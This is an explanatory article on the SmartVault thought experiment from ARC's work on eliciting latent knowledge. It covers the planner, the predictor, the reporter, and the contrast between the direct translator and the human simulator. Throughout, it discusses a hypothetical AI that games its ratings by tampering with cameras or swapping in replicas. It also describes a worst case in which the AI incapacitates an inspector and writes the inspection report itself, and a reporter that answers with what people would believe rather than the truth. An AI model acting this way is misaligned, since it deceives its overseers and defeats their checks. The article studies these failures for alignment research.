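# The SmartVault thought experiment and the reporter in eliciting latent knowledge

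## What happens in the SmartVault?

The SmartVault is an imaginary building in which an artificial intelligence (AI) guards a diamond. It is the standard thought experiment for the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows about the world, including what its observers cannot see. The story comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, published in December 2021 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC is a research organisation that works on making powerful AI systems do what people intend.

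The AI protects the diamond by choosing actions that should lead to good-looking camera footage, but the footage can look good even after the diamond is gone.

### How the vault chooses a plan

The vault has many sensors and actuators. An actuator is any device that acts on the world, such as a lock, a trapdoor or a robot arm. These devices can stop very sophisticated robbers when used in the right combination, but the owner does not know which combinations work and can only watch the room through a camera. The owner therefore builds an AI system to run the actuators.

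The core of the system is the predictor, a learned model. It takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and it forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. Some sequences are simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish. Many are far too complicated. Even then, a person can look at the forecast video and judge whether the result looks good, and the developers train a further model to imitate those judgments. A search procedure, the planner, puts the pieces together. One planning cycle goes like this:

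1. The camera supplies the footage up to the present moment. Say that a robber has just reached the door.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The predictor forecasts the video that would follow.
4. The rating model scores that video as the human rater would.
5. The planner records the score and returns to step 2 with a different sequence.
6. When the search ends, the vault carries out the sequence with the highest score.

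The planner searches for the sequence of actions *a* that maximizes *R*(*P*(*v*, *a*)), where *v* is the footage so far, *P* is the predictor and *R* is the rating model. Because *R* rates only the predicted video, the formula does not directly measure what happens to the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues simplify the planning. Their vault chooses all its actions at once, whereas a real one would act, observe and replan, and they describe a brute-force search where a real planner would use learned shortcuts. They do not think these details change the problem. They also note that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this algorithm "current-RF optimization" (RF for reward function), because the agent judges the future by its current reward function. Such an agent should have no incentive to rewrite its future reward function, since the rewrite earns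 nothing under the current one. The vault's planner therefore gains nothing by corrupting the ratings, but it can still gain by corrupting the video they are based on.

The developers train the predictor, a neural network, rather than writing its rules by hand. Each training recording contains some earlier footage, the actions the vault took and the footage that followed, and the network is trained to forecast the later footage from the rest. The loss is a number that measures how bad a forecast was. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly working out which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would reduce it, then making those changes. In the concrete version that Christiano and colleagues sketch, the network first produces an account of what is likely to happen, then a second account of what did happen once it has the later footage. The loss is the gap between the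 two accounts plus a penalty for having given the real footage a low probability.

That loss measures only how accurately the predictor forecasts what the camera records. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and covers the lens with a picture of it, and the predictor forecasts that picture exactly. Despite the theft, the loss is low because the forecast was correct.

The training distribution is the range of situations that the training examples come from, along with how often each occurs. A model may later encounter a different distribution, a change that researchers call a distributional shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The AI trains on temperatures that average 10°C, then receives reports from hotter countries, where the average is 20°C. In the SmartVault,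 the planner also causes a shift, because a powerful search finds action sequences more elaborate than those in the early recordings. Christiano and colleagues accept that developers might have to retrain the predictor in rounds, on increasingly sophisticated plans, but they set aside the complications of doing so.

### Three outcomes and two ratings

A plan can end in one of three ways that matter to the owner.

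| Outcome | Predicted video | Human rating | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond on its pedestal | Good | The diamond is in the vault |
| Visible theft | Empty pedestal | Bad | The diamond is gone |
| Hidden theft | Diamond on its pedestal | Good | The diamond is gone, and a fake or a doctored camera supplies the image |

The planner uses only the rating, so it scores a hidden theft as high as a safe diamond and avoids only thefts that a person can see. Hidden theft depends on tampering, which here means any action that makes the camera show a safe diamond whether or not the diamond is safe. Tampering includes both interfering with the camera and putting a replica on the pedestal.

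In a popular retelling, Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The human observer sees a diamond and gives a good rating, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves do this. The AI in this version learns by trial and error from rewards and punishments, whereas ARC's SmartVault searches through forecasts, but in both cases the ratings favour actions that make the diamond appear safe, whether or not it is. Astral Codex Ten adds that this can happen without a thief, because an AI that controls the building may find a way to alter the camera's images itself, which will earn good ratings every time.

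Most tampering with a camera would produce a black screen or visual noise, so it may seem far-fetched that a search through lock and motor commands would find a convincing forgery. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later discussion of the same vault, stresses how specific a picture of a diamond is. Millions of pixels have to form the right pattern, the views from several cameras have to be consistent, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. Ordinarily this happens because light reflects off an object whose atoms stay where they are. In one heist that the Alignment Research Center describes, the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays exactly the same, but now because the robber studied the original and built a fake that reflects light the same way.

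So a good forgery is hard to produce, but the planner can find one by searching over action sequences. It rejects every sequence that would garble the picture, because those score badly, and keeps any that would get it right. This requires no intent to deceive, only a thorough enough search that judges sequences solely by how good the video looks.

### A vault with four variables

A small calculation shows why the planner might even prefer a hidden theft to an honest defence. It needs two ideas from probability.

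A latent variable is a fact that somebody does not observe directly. Friedl and colleagues emphasize that a fact can be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune was latent for astronomers who had worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Two parties can also have the same data but differ in what they can infer from it. In another of their examples, a drone streams its laser scans to a human who can see every point but cannot interpret the pattern, while the drone's AI can infer the shapes of the objects around it. In ELK, "latent" means latent for the person who asks the questions. The human rater has only a video and a list of commands too long to follow, so the diamond's presence in the vault is latent for the rater, whose feedback cannot depend directly on whether it is there.

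A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depends on which, with probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. When some of the values are fixed, the net can be used to calculate probabilities for the others. Christiano and colleagues use a large Bayes net to model how a predictor might work internally. In this model, the predictor fixes the early footage and the actions, computes the probability of every combination of values for the remaining variables, and uses those probabilities to forecast the later footage.

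Four variables are enough for a miniature vault:

- **Action**: which plan the vault carries out.
- **Swap**: whether a fake ends up on the pedestal in place of the diamond.
- **Diamond present**: whether the real diamond is still in the room.
- **Camera image**: whether the camera shows a diamond.

Arrows run from the action to the swap, from the swap to the diamond's presence, and from both the swap and the diamond's presence to the camera image.

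In an example with invented numbers, a swap always removes the real diamond and leaves a perfect image. Without a swap, the diamond survives the robbery 90% of the time and the camera shows whatever is really there. The planner compares two plans. "Guard" works the locks and alarms in the ordinary way and leads to a swap 1% of the time. "Decoy" is a complicated series of actuator movements that leads to a swap 98% of the time.

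Once the plan is fixed, three yes-or-no variables remain. They give eight possible worlds, few enough to list and add up their probabilities. For Guard, the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.901. For Decoy, the probability is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.998.

| Plan | Chance that the camera shows a diamond | Chance that the diamond is there | Chance that it is there, given that the camera shows one |
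|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 90.1% | 89.1% | 98.9% |
| Decoy | 99.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The planner picks Decoy. Real protection sometimes fails, and the camera then shows an empty pedestal, so a reliable forgery can score higher than a real attempt to protect the diamond. This advantage grows as the diamond becomes harder to defend.

The last column matters most for what follows. The same image of a diamond is strong evidence of safety under one plan and almost no evidence under the other. This difference is due entirely to the swap, which the rater does not see. The net has to use the swap variable to compute its 99.8%. A real predictor has millions of variables, or none that a person would recognise, and it would have to approximate sums that the miniature vault's net can compute exactly.

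### More cameras and closer attention

The obvious response is to install more cameras, perhaps pointed at one another so that nobody can doctor them all at once, or to tell the raters to look harder. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are a good idea, but they are not willing to rely on them to keep the diamond safe, for two reasons.

The first reason is that the defence may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. Whether it does is a matter of luck, because it depends on which sensors the developers thought of and which tricks the planner can find. ARC wants training methods that work even in the worst case. The second reason is that an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in a contest with a system that searches for ways to fool people, and has to keep winning it.

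Paying closer attention stops helping sooner than adding sensors does. If the forged video matches the real one pixel for pixel, even a careful viewer has nothing to notice, and people cannot follow the action sequence, which might contain a clue. Someone could walk into the vault and check, but Christiano and colleagues count such a visitor as one more sensor, though an important one. In their worst case, the vault, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitor and writes the inspection report itself.

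After the report came out, several researchers proposed cleverer ways to use sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* answers some of them and argues that no sensor would help against certain kinds of tampering. In its extreme example, many tiny hidden machines take apart the objects in the room and imitate them from then on, even producing a yolk when somebody cracks an egg. A less exotic system might search for sensors and tamper with each one it found.

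Another proposal has a second AI design an experiment that would expose the deception, for instance by walking the owner through building an X-ray machine. This can also fail, because the vault may have corrupted the instruments that record the result, or because the experiment may itself be tampering that makes a sound vault look suspicious. A further test judges a room by how few steps it takes to produce evidence of foul play, on the theory that exposing an old forgery is quicker than staging a new one. Alignment Research Center replies with a hypothetical forgery that takes 10*N* + 100 steps to set up and *N* steps to undo. If the forgery took 200 steps to set up, it takes 10 to undo, and the test catches it. If it took 1,100 steps, it takes 100 to undo, which is as many as the shortest new forgery would take to set up. Beyond that point, further tampering by the vault makes the room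 look cleaner.

Alignment Research Center presents these stories only as possibilities. It puts no probabilities on them and allows that the proposals may work in practice. The argument shows that extra sensors are not guaranteed to work, but they might well be enough against a system only slightly cleverer than its guards. Astral Codex Ten takes a similar view of the obvious fixes, such as giving the raters a 3D model of the whole room or hiring a good security expert to protect the camera. These would be the first things to try with a real vault, but the vault stands for any situation in which people cannot be certain that their sources of information are sound.

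### Leaving such systems unbuilt

Developers could also avoid the problem altogether by refusing to build any AI that picks plans by their predicted results when people cannot understand the plans. A vault restricted to plans its owner can understand would never run Decoy. Christiano and colleagues agree that this would remove the risk, but they worry that someone may build such an AI anyway. If searching through incomprehensible plans turns out to be a very effective way to use powerful AI, companies and governments will have strong incentives to do it despite the danger. For the same reason, they do not count on developers using only narrow models that each cover one well-understood domain.

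This part of the case rests on a forecast about technology and competition. Readers who expect comprehensible plans to do nearly as well, or governments to enforce a ban, will find it less convincing. ARC aims to make abstention unnecessary with a method that would let developers keep the powerful search but remove the reward for fooling the camera. If the raters could find out that a plan involves a swap, they could mark it down however good the video looked, without needing to understand how the swap worked. ARC proposes to get that information from the predictor itself by training a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

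## What is the reporter, and when does its answer count as honest?

The reporter is an extra output, or head, on the predictor's neural network. In a simplified picture from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor has two stages. The first works out what is happening in the vault, and the second turns the result into a video. The reporter shares the first stage but has its own second stage, which turns the same result into answers in human language. A real network may not divide so neatly.

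The sharing matters because, like the miniature vault's net, a network that correctly forecasts the image after a swap must have accounted for the swap somewhere in its first stage. A talk on the work of Christiano and colleagues gives the more ordinary example of a model that forecasts the next frame of a video, which may work out the positions and velocities of the objects in it because that helps it forecast well. The reporter's job is to put this kind of information into words.

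### What the reporter receives and returns

In the concrete version that Christiano and colleagues sketch, the predictor represents a situation as a list of numbers, *z*. The video head turns *z* into footage. The reporter takes *z* and a question, and returns an answer. The footage is not a separate input to the reporter, but because it can be produced from *z*, whatever appears on screen is available to the reporter too.

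One round of the reporter's training goes like this:

1. The developers draw a recording at random. It contains some earlier footage, the vault's actions and the footage that followed.
2. A labeler studies the recording and asks a question that seems to have one clear answer.
3. The predictor turns the whole recording, later footage included, into *z*.
4. The reporter answers the question from *z*.
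5. The labeler scores the answer. A good answer gets a loss of zero.
6. Gradient descent adjusts the reporter to lower its loss.

The planner evaluates a plan before the later footage exists. At that point, the reporter has to work from the predictor's advance account of what will happen, so "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" means whether the diamond will be there after the vault carries out the plan.

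The human rater now judges each plan by both the predicted video and the reporter's answers. If the video hides a theft, the rating changes from good to bad when the reporter says the diamond is gone. The same answer changes little when the video shows an empty pedestal, since the rater would already rate that plan badly. The planner now maximizes *R*(*P*(*v*, *a*), *A*) instead of *R*(*P*(*v*, *a*)), where *A* is the reporter's answers about that plan.

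In the miniature vault, the planner chose Decoy when the rater judged by the video alone. Suppose the rater now approves an outcome only if the camera shows a diamond and an honest reporter answers "yes". A plan's score is then the chance that the diamond is really there, which is 89.1% for Guard and 1.8% for Decoy, so the planner chooses Guard. If the reporter instead answered "yes" to every convincing image, the scores would be the same as on the video alone, and the planner would choose Decoy again.

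### The formal statement

Christiano and colleagues state the problem for any model that gained some knowledge as gradient descent reduced its loss. The model might forecast video, predict how people label images, or act in the world for rewards. They start from an "unaligned benchmark", the model developers would train if they ignored the problem, and ask for a modified version that also answers questions.

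| Symbol | Meaning | In the SmartVault |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | The architecture, a network design whose internal numbers training has yet to set | The predictor's network |
| *θ* | Those internal numbers | The settings that turn footage and actions into a forecast |
| *L* | The loss that training lowers | The error in forecasting footage |
| *M*⁺ | A modified architecture with the same inputs and outputs, which can also answer a question once it has produced everything else | The predictor with a reporter attached |
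| *Q* | A question in natural language | "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" |
| *A*, *A*′ | The answer that *M*⁺ gives, and some other possible answer | "Yes" and "no" |

A solution consists of *M*⁺ and a way to train it, either from scratch with a modified loss or by training *M* first and then fine-tuning. It has to meet four conditions:

- Training *M*⁺ takes a similar amount of computation to training *M*.
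- The trained *M*⁺ runs in a similar time to the trained *M*.
- When nobody asks a question, *M*⁺ achieves a similar loss *L* to the trained *M*.
- When somebody asks *Q*, the model does not unambiguously "know" that its answer *A* is worse than some other answer *A*′.

The conditions on computation, time and loss keep the honest system competitive. Developers could easily get honest answers by building a weak predictor that uses only familiar human concepts, but its forecasts might be worse, and a rival without this restriction would then have the better vault. A solution can therefore use only slightly more computation and time than the benchmark, and have only slightly higher loss.

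The last condition, honesty, allows a false answer. Suppose a thief uses a trick that the predictor does not model, and the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay where it is. If the reporter answers "yes, the diamond is still there", the answer is false but honest, because nothing in the predictor's model of events supports "no". The same answer is dishonest if the predictor forecasts the image correctly only because its model includes a replica. An elicitation method can therefore give the owner at most the information the predictor has.

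Christiano and colleagues put "know" in quotation marks because they have no formal definition of it. They give informal criteria and rely on human judgment to decide whether the word applies. They consider this good enough as long as every known method fails in cases that nobody would dispute.

### Training on the easy cases

Labelers can't train a reporter by correcting its answers about hidden thefts unless they have some independent way to learn what happened, because these are the kind of cases they get wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore begin with a baseline method that uses only the easy cases.

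In the baseline, a weak AI runs the vault's actuators. Its plans are simple enough that people can understand everything that happens by studying the video and the list of actions. It sometimes tampers with a sensor, but in obvious ways, such as dropping a cloth over a camera. The labelers answer questions about these episodes and skip any they are unsure of. The developers train the reporter on these answers, then attach it to the powerful planner and hope it also answers honestly about plans that no labeler could follow.

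The predictor has to understand a situation to forecast it, whether or not a person could understand it too. The reporter can draw on that understanding, so the most natural way for it to answer a question may be to translate what the predictor already knows into human language. This gives us decent reason to hope that a reporter that learned to translate on easy cases would also translate on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, and they remark that people who are optimistic about making AI safe often seem to take something like it for granted.

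Any such hope also depends on training avoiding gratuitously odd solutions. A reporter could fit every label and still follow the rule "answer correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case say 'banana'". Christiano and colleagues expect ordinary regularization, meaning techniques that steer training towards simpler solutions, to prevent such rules, and they do not count them against the baseline. They worry instead about a far less odd reporter, one that gives whatever answer a human would reach from the video and the actions.

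### The builder and the breaker

Nobody had a superhuman vault to test the baseline on, so ARC tests methods by argument, in a game between two roles. The builder proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and the breaker looks for situations in which they fail. Applied to the baseline, a round runs as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training method: train the reporter on cases that people are sure about.
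2. The breaker proposes a test case, a way the world might be in which the method could fail. Here the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, but with different ones.
3. The builder describes the reporter that ought to result, one that translates from the predictor's net into the human's.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, one that reasons as the human would from what the camera shows.
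5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible, demand more detail and look for a contradiction in it.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise the builder needs a new method, though in practice the builder often gets to revise the description of the good reporter first. The game ends when nobody can break a method on paper, or when a test case defeats every method anyone can think of.

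The breaker's test case can be unlikely, as long as it is consistent and physically possible. A method that fails in any such case counts as a failure. Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for this strict standard. They fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, because the two players can try many methods on paper in the time it takes to test one by experiment.

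Many of the machine-learning researchers Christiano and colleagues had spoken to were sceptical of this kind of theory, because results rarely correct it and its link to real risks can be thin. Christiano and colleagues share much of that worry, but they reply that counterexamples can correct the theory, provided that either player could make a claim fully precise if the other insisted. To show that such precision is possible, they work through one case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and write both the good and the bad reporter as short programs.

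This standard can reject a method that would have worked on every AI anyone ever builds. A method's failure in this game is therefore weak evidence that it would fail in practice, and Christiano and colleagues expect a best-guess practical approach to reuse many of the ideas they break. They were also unsure whether the game can be won. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

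### What a counterexample has to show

To win, the breaker must describe a case where the model gives a plainly bad answer despite knowing better, not just a wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues divide this requirement into three claims.

The model must understand the question, and it understands well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved. For example, a model that can predict how people would talk about replicas, photographs and empty pedestals has what it needs to understand "Is the diamond still in the room?"

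The reporter's answer must also be unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete that the human can easily understand, even if the events that led up to it were beyond human understanding. The situation should also be clear-cut. A robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original has clearly committed a robbery. But if somebody replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, people could disagree about whether the diamond was still there, so a wrong answer about that case would not win the game.

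Finally, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The best sign is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while its answers deny that the event happened. If the vault's model predicts a picture of a diamond because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal, and the reporter answers that the real diamond is still there, all three claims hold.

### Why the questions stay plain

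Everything so far concerns what Christiano and colleagues call narrow elicitation. They want honest answers to questions that the person asking already understands, and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. The reporter does not have to explain new concepts, settle borderline cases or say whether an outcome is good. The questions are also about the world outside the machine. The answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" does not depend on what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying", so nobody has to define those words for a machine.

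The reporter has to be right about why things look normal. If a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, this is usually because it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If somebody swapped it for a carefully chosen double in between, that explanation is plainly false, even if the swap relied on physics that no human knows. The reporter does not have to describe that physics. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance", or an admission that something beyond human understanding was responsible, but not the answer that the chair had been there all along.

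The same test shows the limit of what narrow elicitation requires. Imagine that tiny machines in Bob's brain steer his neurons. Alice asks him for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says seven. She had no explanation for the number beyond randomness, so an account of why he said it can acceptably leave out the machines. When she then asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris, she does have an explanation, that he learned the fact and remembers it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have recalled the fact, it is unambiguously wrong to answer that he said "Paris" because he learned it in school.

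Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that a powerful AI would not need to answer much grander questions than these. If AI systems can keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. Safety is also easy to judge when things are going well, because if it is debatable whether the people on camera are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

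*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sketches how an AI could choose its actions on this basis. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now, one for each action the AI might take, and decides which they would rather trust with later decisions. In one future the person has eaten, and in another they have missed a meal. Plain answers from the reporter are enough to choose between the two. The chosen version then picks a successor in the same way, and this continues until somebody far along the chain is wise enough to judge the long-term results.

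This argument is looser than the rest. A ten-second advertisement designed with superhuman skill could lead someone to decide, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, and no plain question asked along the way would reveal anything wrong. Christiano and colleagues admit that narrow elicitation would miss such manipulation. They suggest comparing many futures that look equally good in advance, including futures with other advertisements, and distrusting a conclusion that turns up in only one of them, but they are not sure this works. The case for starting with plain questions does not depend on this remedy, because a method that cannot elicit honest answers about the diamond will not do better with a harder subject.

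### Is this just trusting the AI?

One objection is that asking the AI whether the diamond is safe would be pointless, because an owner who cannot trust it to protect the diamond has no reason to trust its answer. An AI that would deceive people with a video could presumably also lie when questioned.

Neither the planner nor the predictor needs any intent to deceive, although the objection assumes that the vault is a single agent with something to hide. The reporter is trained separately, and its training rewards good answers rather than high ratings for plans. It could therefore expose a bad plan that the planner had scored highly on the video alone.

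However, training the reporter separately does not make it trustworthy. Once its answers count towards the rating, the planner searches for plans that produce good answers as well as good video. If the reporter is wrong about even one kind of tampering, a thorough search will tend to find plans that use it. To trust a reassuring "yes", the owner needs an argument that the training method produces an honest reporter, which is why ARC defines the problem as a search for such a method.

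The objection is stronger if the predictor contains its own planner, with goals that honest answers would hinder. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea how hard elicitation would be in that case, and they focus on the simpler case where the predictor only predicts what will happen. Even then, the baseline has only human answers to easy questions to guide it in producing a reporter that translates the predictor's account.

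## Why do correct human labels fail to single out an honest reporter?

Training on easy cases rewards a reporter for matching the labelers' answers, but at least two different reporters can match all of them. A direct translator answers from the predictor's internal model of the situation. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions. On an easy case the person's conclusion is true, so the two reporters agree. They disagree only on some of the hard cases, and the labelers skipped all of those cases.

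Both names come from Christiano and colleagues, and researchers still use them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under oversight of varying strength, explains ELK through the same contrast.

### A net for the predictor and a net for the labeler

To define the two reporters exactly, Christiano and colleagues imagine a test case in which the predictor and the labeler reason with their own Bayes nets. The predictor's net can contain anything that helps it forecast video, from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. The labeler's net contains the things people think about, such as diamonds, robbers and cameras. To label a case, the labeler looks at the early footage, the actions and the later footage, infers the probabilities of the remaining nodes' states, and answers the question using the nodes it concerns.

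A related post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, writes the labeler's procedure as a formula:

HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, Pr(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))

Here *q* is the question, *s* is a possible history of the world as the labeler understands it, *O*(*s*) is what the labeler would observe in that history, and *ω* is what the labeler actually observed. The labeler keeps the histories that fit the observations, weighs them by probability and puts the result into words. This idealized labeler never reasons badly, but can still reach a false conclusion when the observations are misleading.

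Under ARC's worst-case standard, the test case only has to be possible, so it can model a trained network and a human mind as tidy Bayes nets even though nobody expects them to be.

### How the direct translator answers

The direct translator converts the predictor's net into the labeler's:

1. The predictor computes how likely each combination of values is for the nodes in its own net.
2. For each node in the labeler's net, the translator applies a function that turns some of the predictor's nodes into a value for that node.
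3. The translator answers from the nodes that the labeler would have used for the question.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the second step with the diamond's location. The labeler's net might have a single node for the location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a node for every position (*x*, *y*, *z*), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The function that connects them is a simple loop that goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then sets the labeler's node to the value that covers that position.

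If the predictor's net spreads probability over several positions for the diamond, the translator adds up the probabilities of the positions that match each value of the labeler's node. Suppose the net gives 0.02 to the diamond being on the pedestal, 0.95 to positions inside a robber's pack and 0.03 to positions abroad. The labeler's node gets 0.02 for "inside the SmartVault", and the translator reports a 2% chance that the diamond is there.

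Christiano and colleagues have no general recipe for such functions and no precise reason to expect that they always exist. Their intuition is that both nets forecast well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so a function could translate from the predictor's net to reality and then to the labeler's net. Their counterexample only needs cases where the right translation is obvious, such as the position of a diamond.

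### How the human simulator answers

The human simulator takes much less from the predictor:

1. It extracts the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage, and ignores the rest of the predictor's net.
2. It enters these three items into a copy of the labeler's net.
3. It infers the values of the other nodes as the labeler would.
4. It answers from the nodes that the labeler would have used.

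If the predictor's net includes a swap, the first step loses that information unless the swap leaves a trace that a person would notice. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as filling in the labeler's net with what the labeler should believe, while the human simulator fills it in with what the labeler would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a Game of Life example to define both reporters as procedures. People in its grid world can see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. From changes in these counts they infer familiar objects, such as a "D", which has five cells and moves diagonally. The predictor assigns a probability to every history of the grid that fits the observations. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern of a D and adds the probabilities of all the histories that contain it at the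 place and time in question. For each history, the human simulator works out the counts a person would see and applies the person's inference to them. It then averages the answers, weighted by the probability of each history. When the counts mislead people, the human simulator repeats their mistake even though the predictor's histories contain the right cells.

### One hard case

A variant of the miniature vault, again with invented numbers, shows how much the answers can differ. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the diamond stays in the vault unless somebody swaps it for a replica, and the camera shows a perfect diamond either way.

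The vault carries out a long series of lock and motor commands. The labeler cannot follow them and estimates from experience that the chance of a swap is 1%. The predictor's net traces the commands through to a replica on the pedestal and puts the chance of a swap at 98%.

Next comes the video. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each explanation by how strongly that explanation predicted the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The image of a diamond was certain with or without a swap, so:

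- For the labeler, the chance of a swap is (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01.
- For the predictor, it is (0.98 × 1) / (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1) = 0.98.

| Reporter | Whose net supplies the answer | Chance of a swap, given the video | Reported chance that the diamond is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | The labeler's | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Direct translator | The predictor's | 0.98 | 0.02 |

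A careful person who could not read the commands should say 0.99, but 0.99 would be a dishonest report of what the predictor has worked out.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also compares two worlds that look identical on video, only one of which still has the diamond on its pedestal. When asked whether the diamond is there, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, because its answer depends only on what a person would observe. The direct translator answers "yes" only in the world that still has the diamond, and "no" in the other.

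### A thousand easy cases

Suppose the developers train the reporter on 1,000 easy cases, each with a correct label. On every case, both reporters give the correct answer a probability of 0.99. Log loss, a standard score for such answers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to the label. Each case adds −ln 0.99 = 0.01005, so each reporter has a total loss of 10.05.

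Another way to see the tie is through likelihoods. A reporter's likelihood is the probability it gives to the whole set of labels, which here is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, for both. The likelihood ratio, one likelihood divided by the other, is therefore exactly 1. Bayes' rule says that

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

so the odds after training are the same as before. Someone who began by thinking the direct translator three times as likely as the human simulator should still think so, and so should someone who began with the opposite view. Another million easy cases would not help, because each one multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.99. Only a case on which the reporters disagree could change the odds, and labelers who skip everything doubtful will not supply one.

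The calculation is an analogy, since gradient descent does not calculate odds. The prior stands for inductive bias, which is everything about the network and its training, other than the labels, that affects which rule it learns when several fit. A likelihood ratio of 1 means that inductive bias alone determines which of the two reporters the network learns.

The argument also applies outside the SmartVault. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training snippets and gets every one right. The model could learn to predict which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct, and either would fit the labels. The two predictions differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

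### When five labels are wrong

Now suppose that 5 of the 1,000 labels are wrong because of how the labeler reasons, perhaps because an unusually good replica fooled the labeler each time. The human simulator makes the same inferences and so the same mistakes, so it gives a probability of 0.99 to all 1,000 labels. The direct translator gives 0.99 to the truth and only 0.01 to each wrong label, so its loss on each wrong label is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.605.

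| Reporter | Loss on 995 correct labels | Loss on 5 wrong labels | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10.00 | 23.03 | 33.03 | 0.033 |
| Human simulator | 10.00 | 0.05 | 10.05 | 0.010 |

The gap is about 23 nats (natural-logarithm units), or about 33 bits. The likelihood ratio is now 99⁵, roughly 9.5 billion to one in favour of the human simulator, so the prior would have to favour the direct translator by more than that to keep it ahead. Adjusting the translator's confidence barely helps, since its total loss is still 31.5 at the best single level, 0.995.

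Whether a 33-bit gap matters depends on how much simpler the direct translator is than the human simulator. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its prior probability, so that training favours simple rules. The direct translator then wins if its description is more than 33 bits shorter than the human simulator's, which is about four typed characters at eight bits each. Each further error of this kind adds another 6.6 bits, so if the error rate stays the same, a million cases will produce a gap of about 33,000 bits. Adding easy cases does not change the odds when the labels are perfect, but it lowers the direct translator's odds when the labels contain predictable errors.

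This is partly why Christiano and colleagues study perfect labels first. A training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a few errors, and the more strongly it favoured the translator, the more errors it would tolerate. They also think there are many promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors, whereas correcting the inductive bias looks more like a fundamental obstacle.

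*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) puts more weight on labeling errors. In its example, one person places objects in front of an AI's webcam while another presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry on the pedestal. The developers want the AI to learn what a strawberry is, but the labels are button presses, which come at the end of a causal chain. The strawberry affects how the scene looks, which affects what the second person believes and so whether they press the button. A rule about these later links fits the correct labels, and it also fits the mistaken ones, such as a press when a plastic strawberry fools the person. A rule only about strawberries doesn't fit the mistaken labels.

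An unpredictable error would not favour either reporter, since both would lose 4.605 on it. Yudkowsky's example suggests that a capable learner may find few such errors. The second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Even this is partly predictable, because wrong presses are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a sufficiently advanced AI, the best predictor of the labels will always include a model of the labeler and of anything else that might press the button. He warns that this problem may not show up early, since an AI might understand strawberries long before it understands the labeler's psychology, but he does not think it is impossible to solve.

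Even correct labels can favour the human simulator if the developers score answers on their exact wording. According to a comment on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, most questions can be answered correctly in many ways, and predicting which answer a person will choose takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. If four wordings are equally good and the labeler's choice is predictable, a direct translator that picks one at random loses 2 bits on every case. Over 1,000 cases it loses 2,000 bits, far more than it loses on the five wrong labels. ARC's concrete version of the baseline avoids this by giving any good answer a loss of zero.

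### Why the planner finds the cases that matter

If training produces the human simulator, the planner again has an incentive to tamper. The simulator can only give answers that a person would already have reached from the video and the actions, so a plan that fools the rater also gets a reassuring answer.

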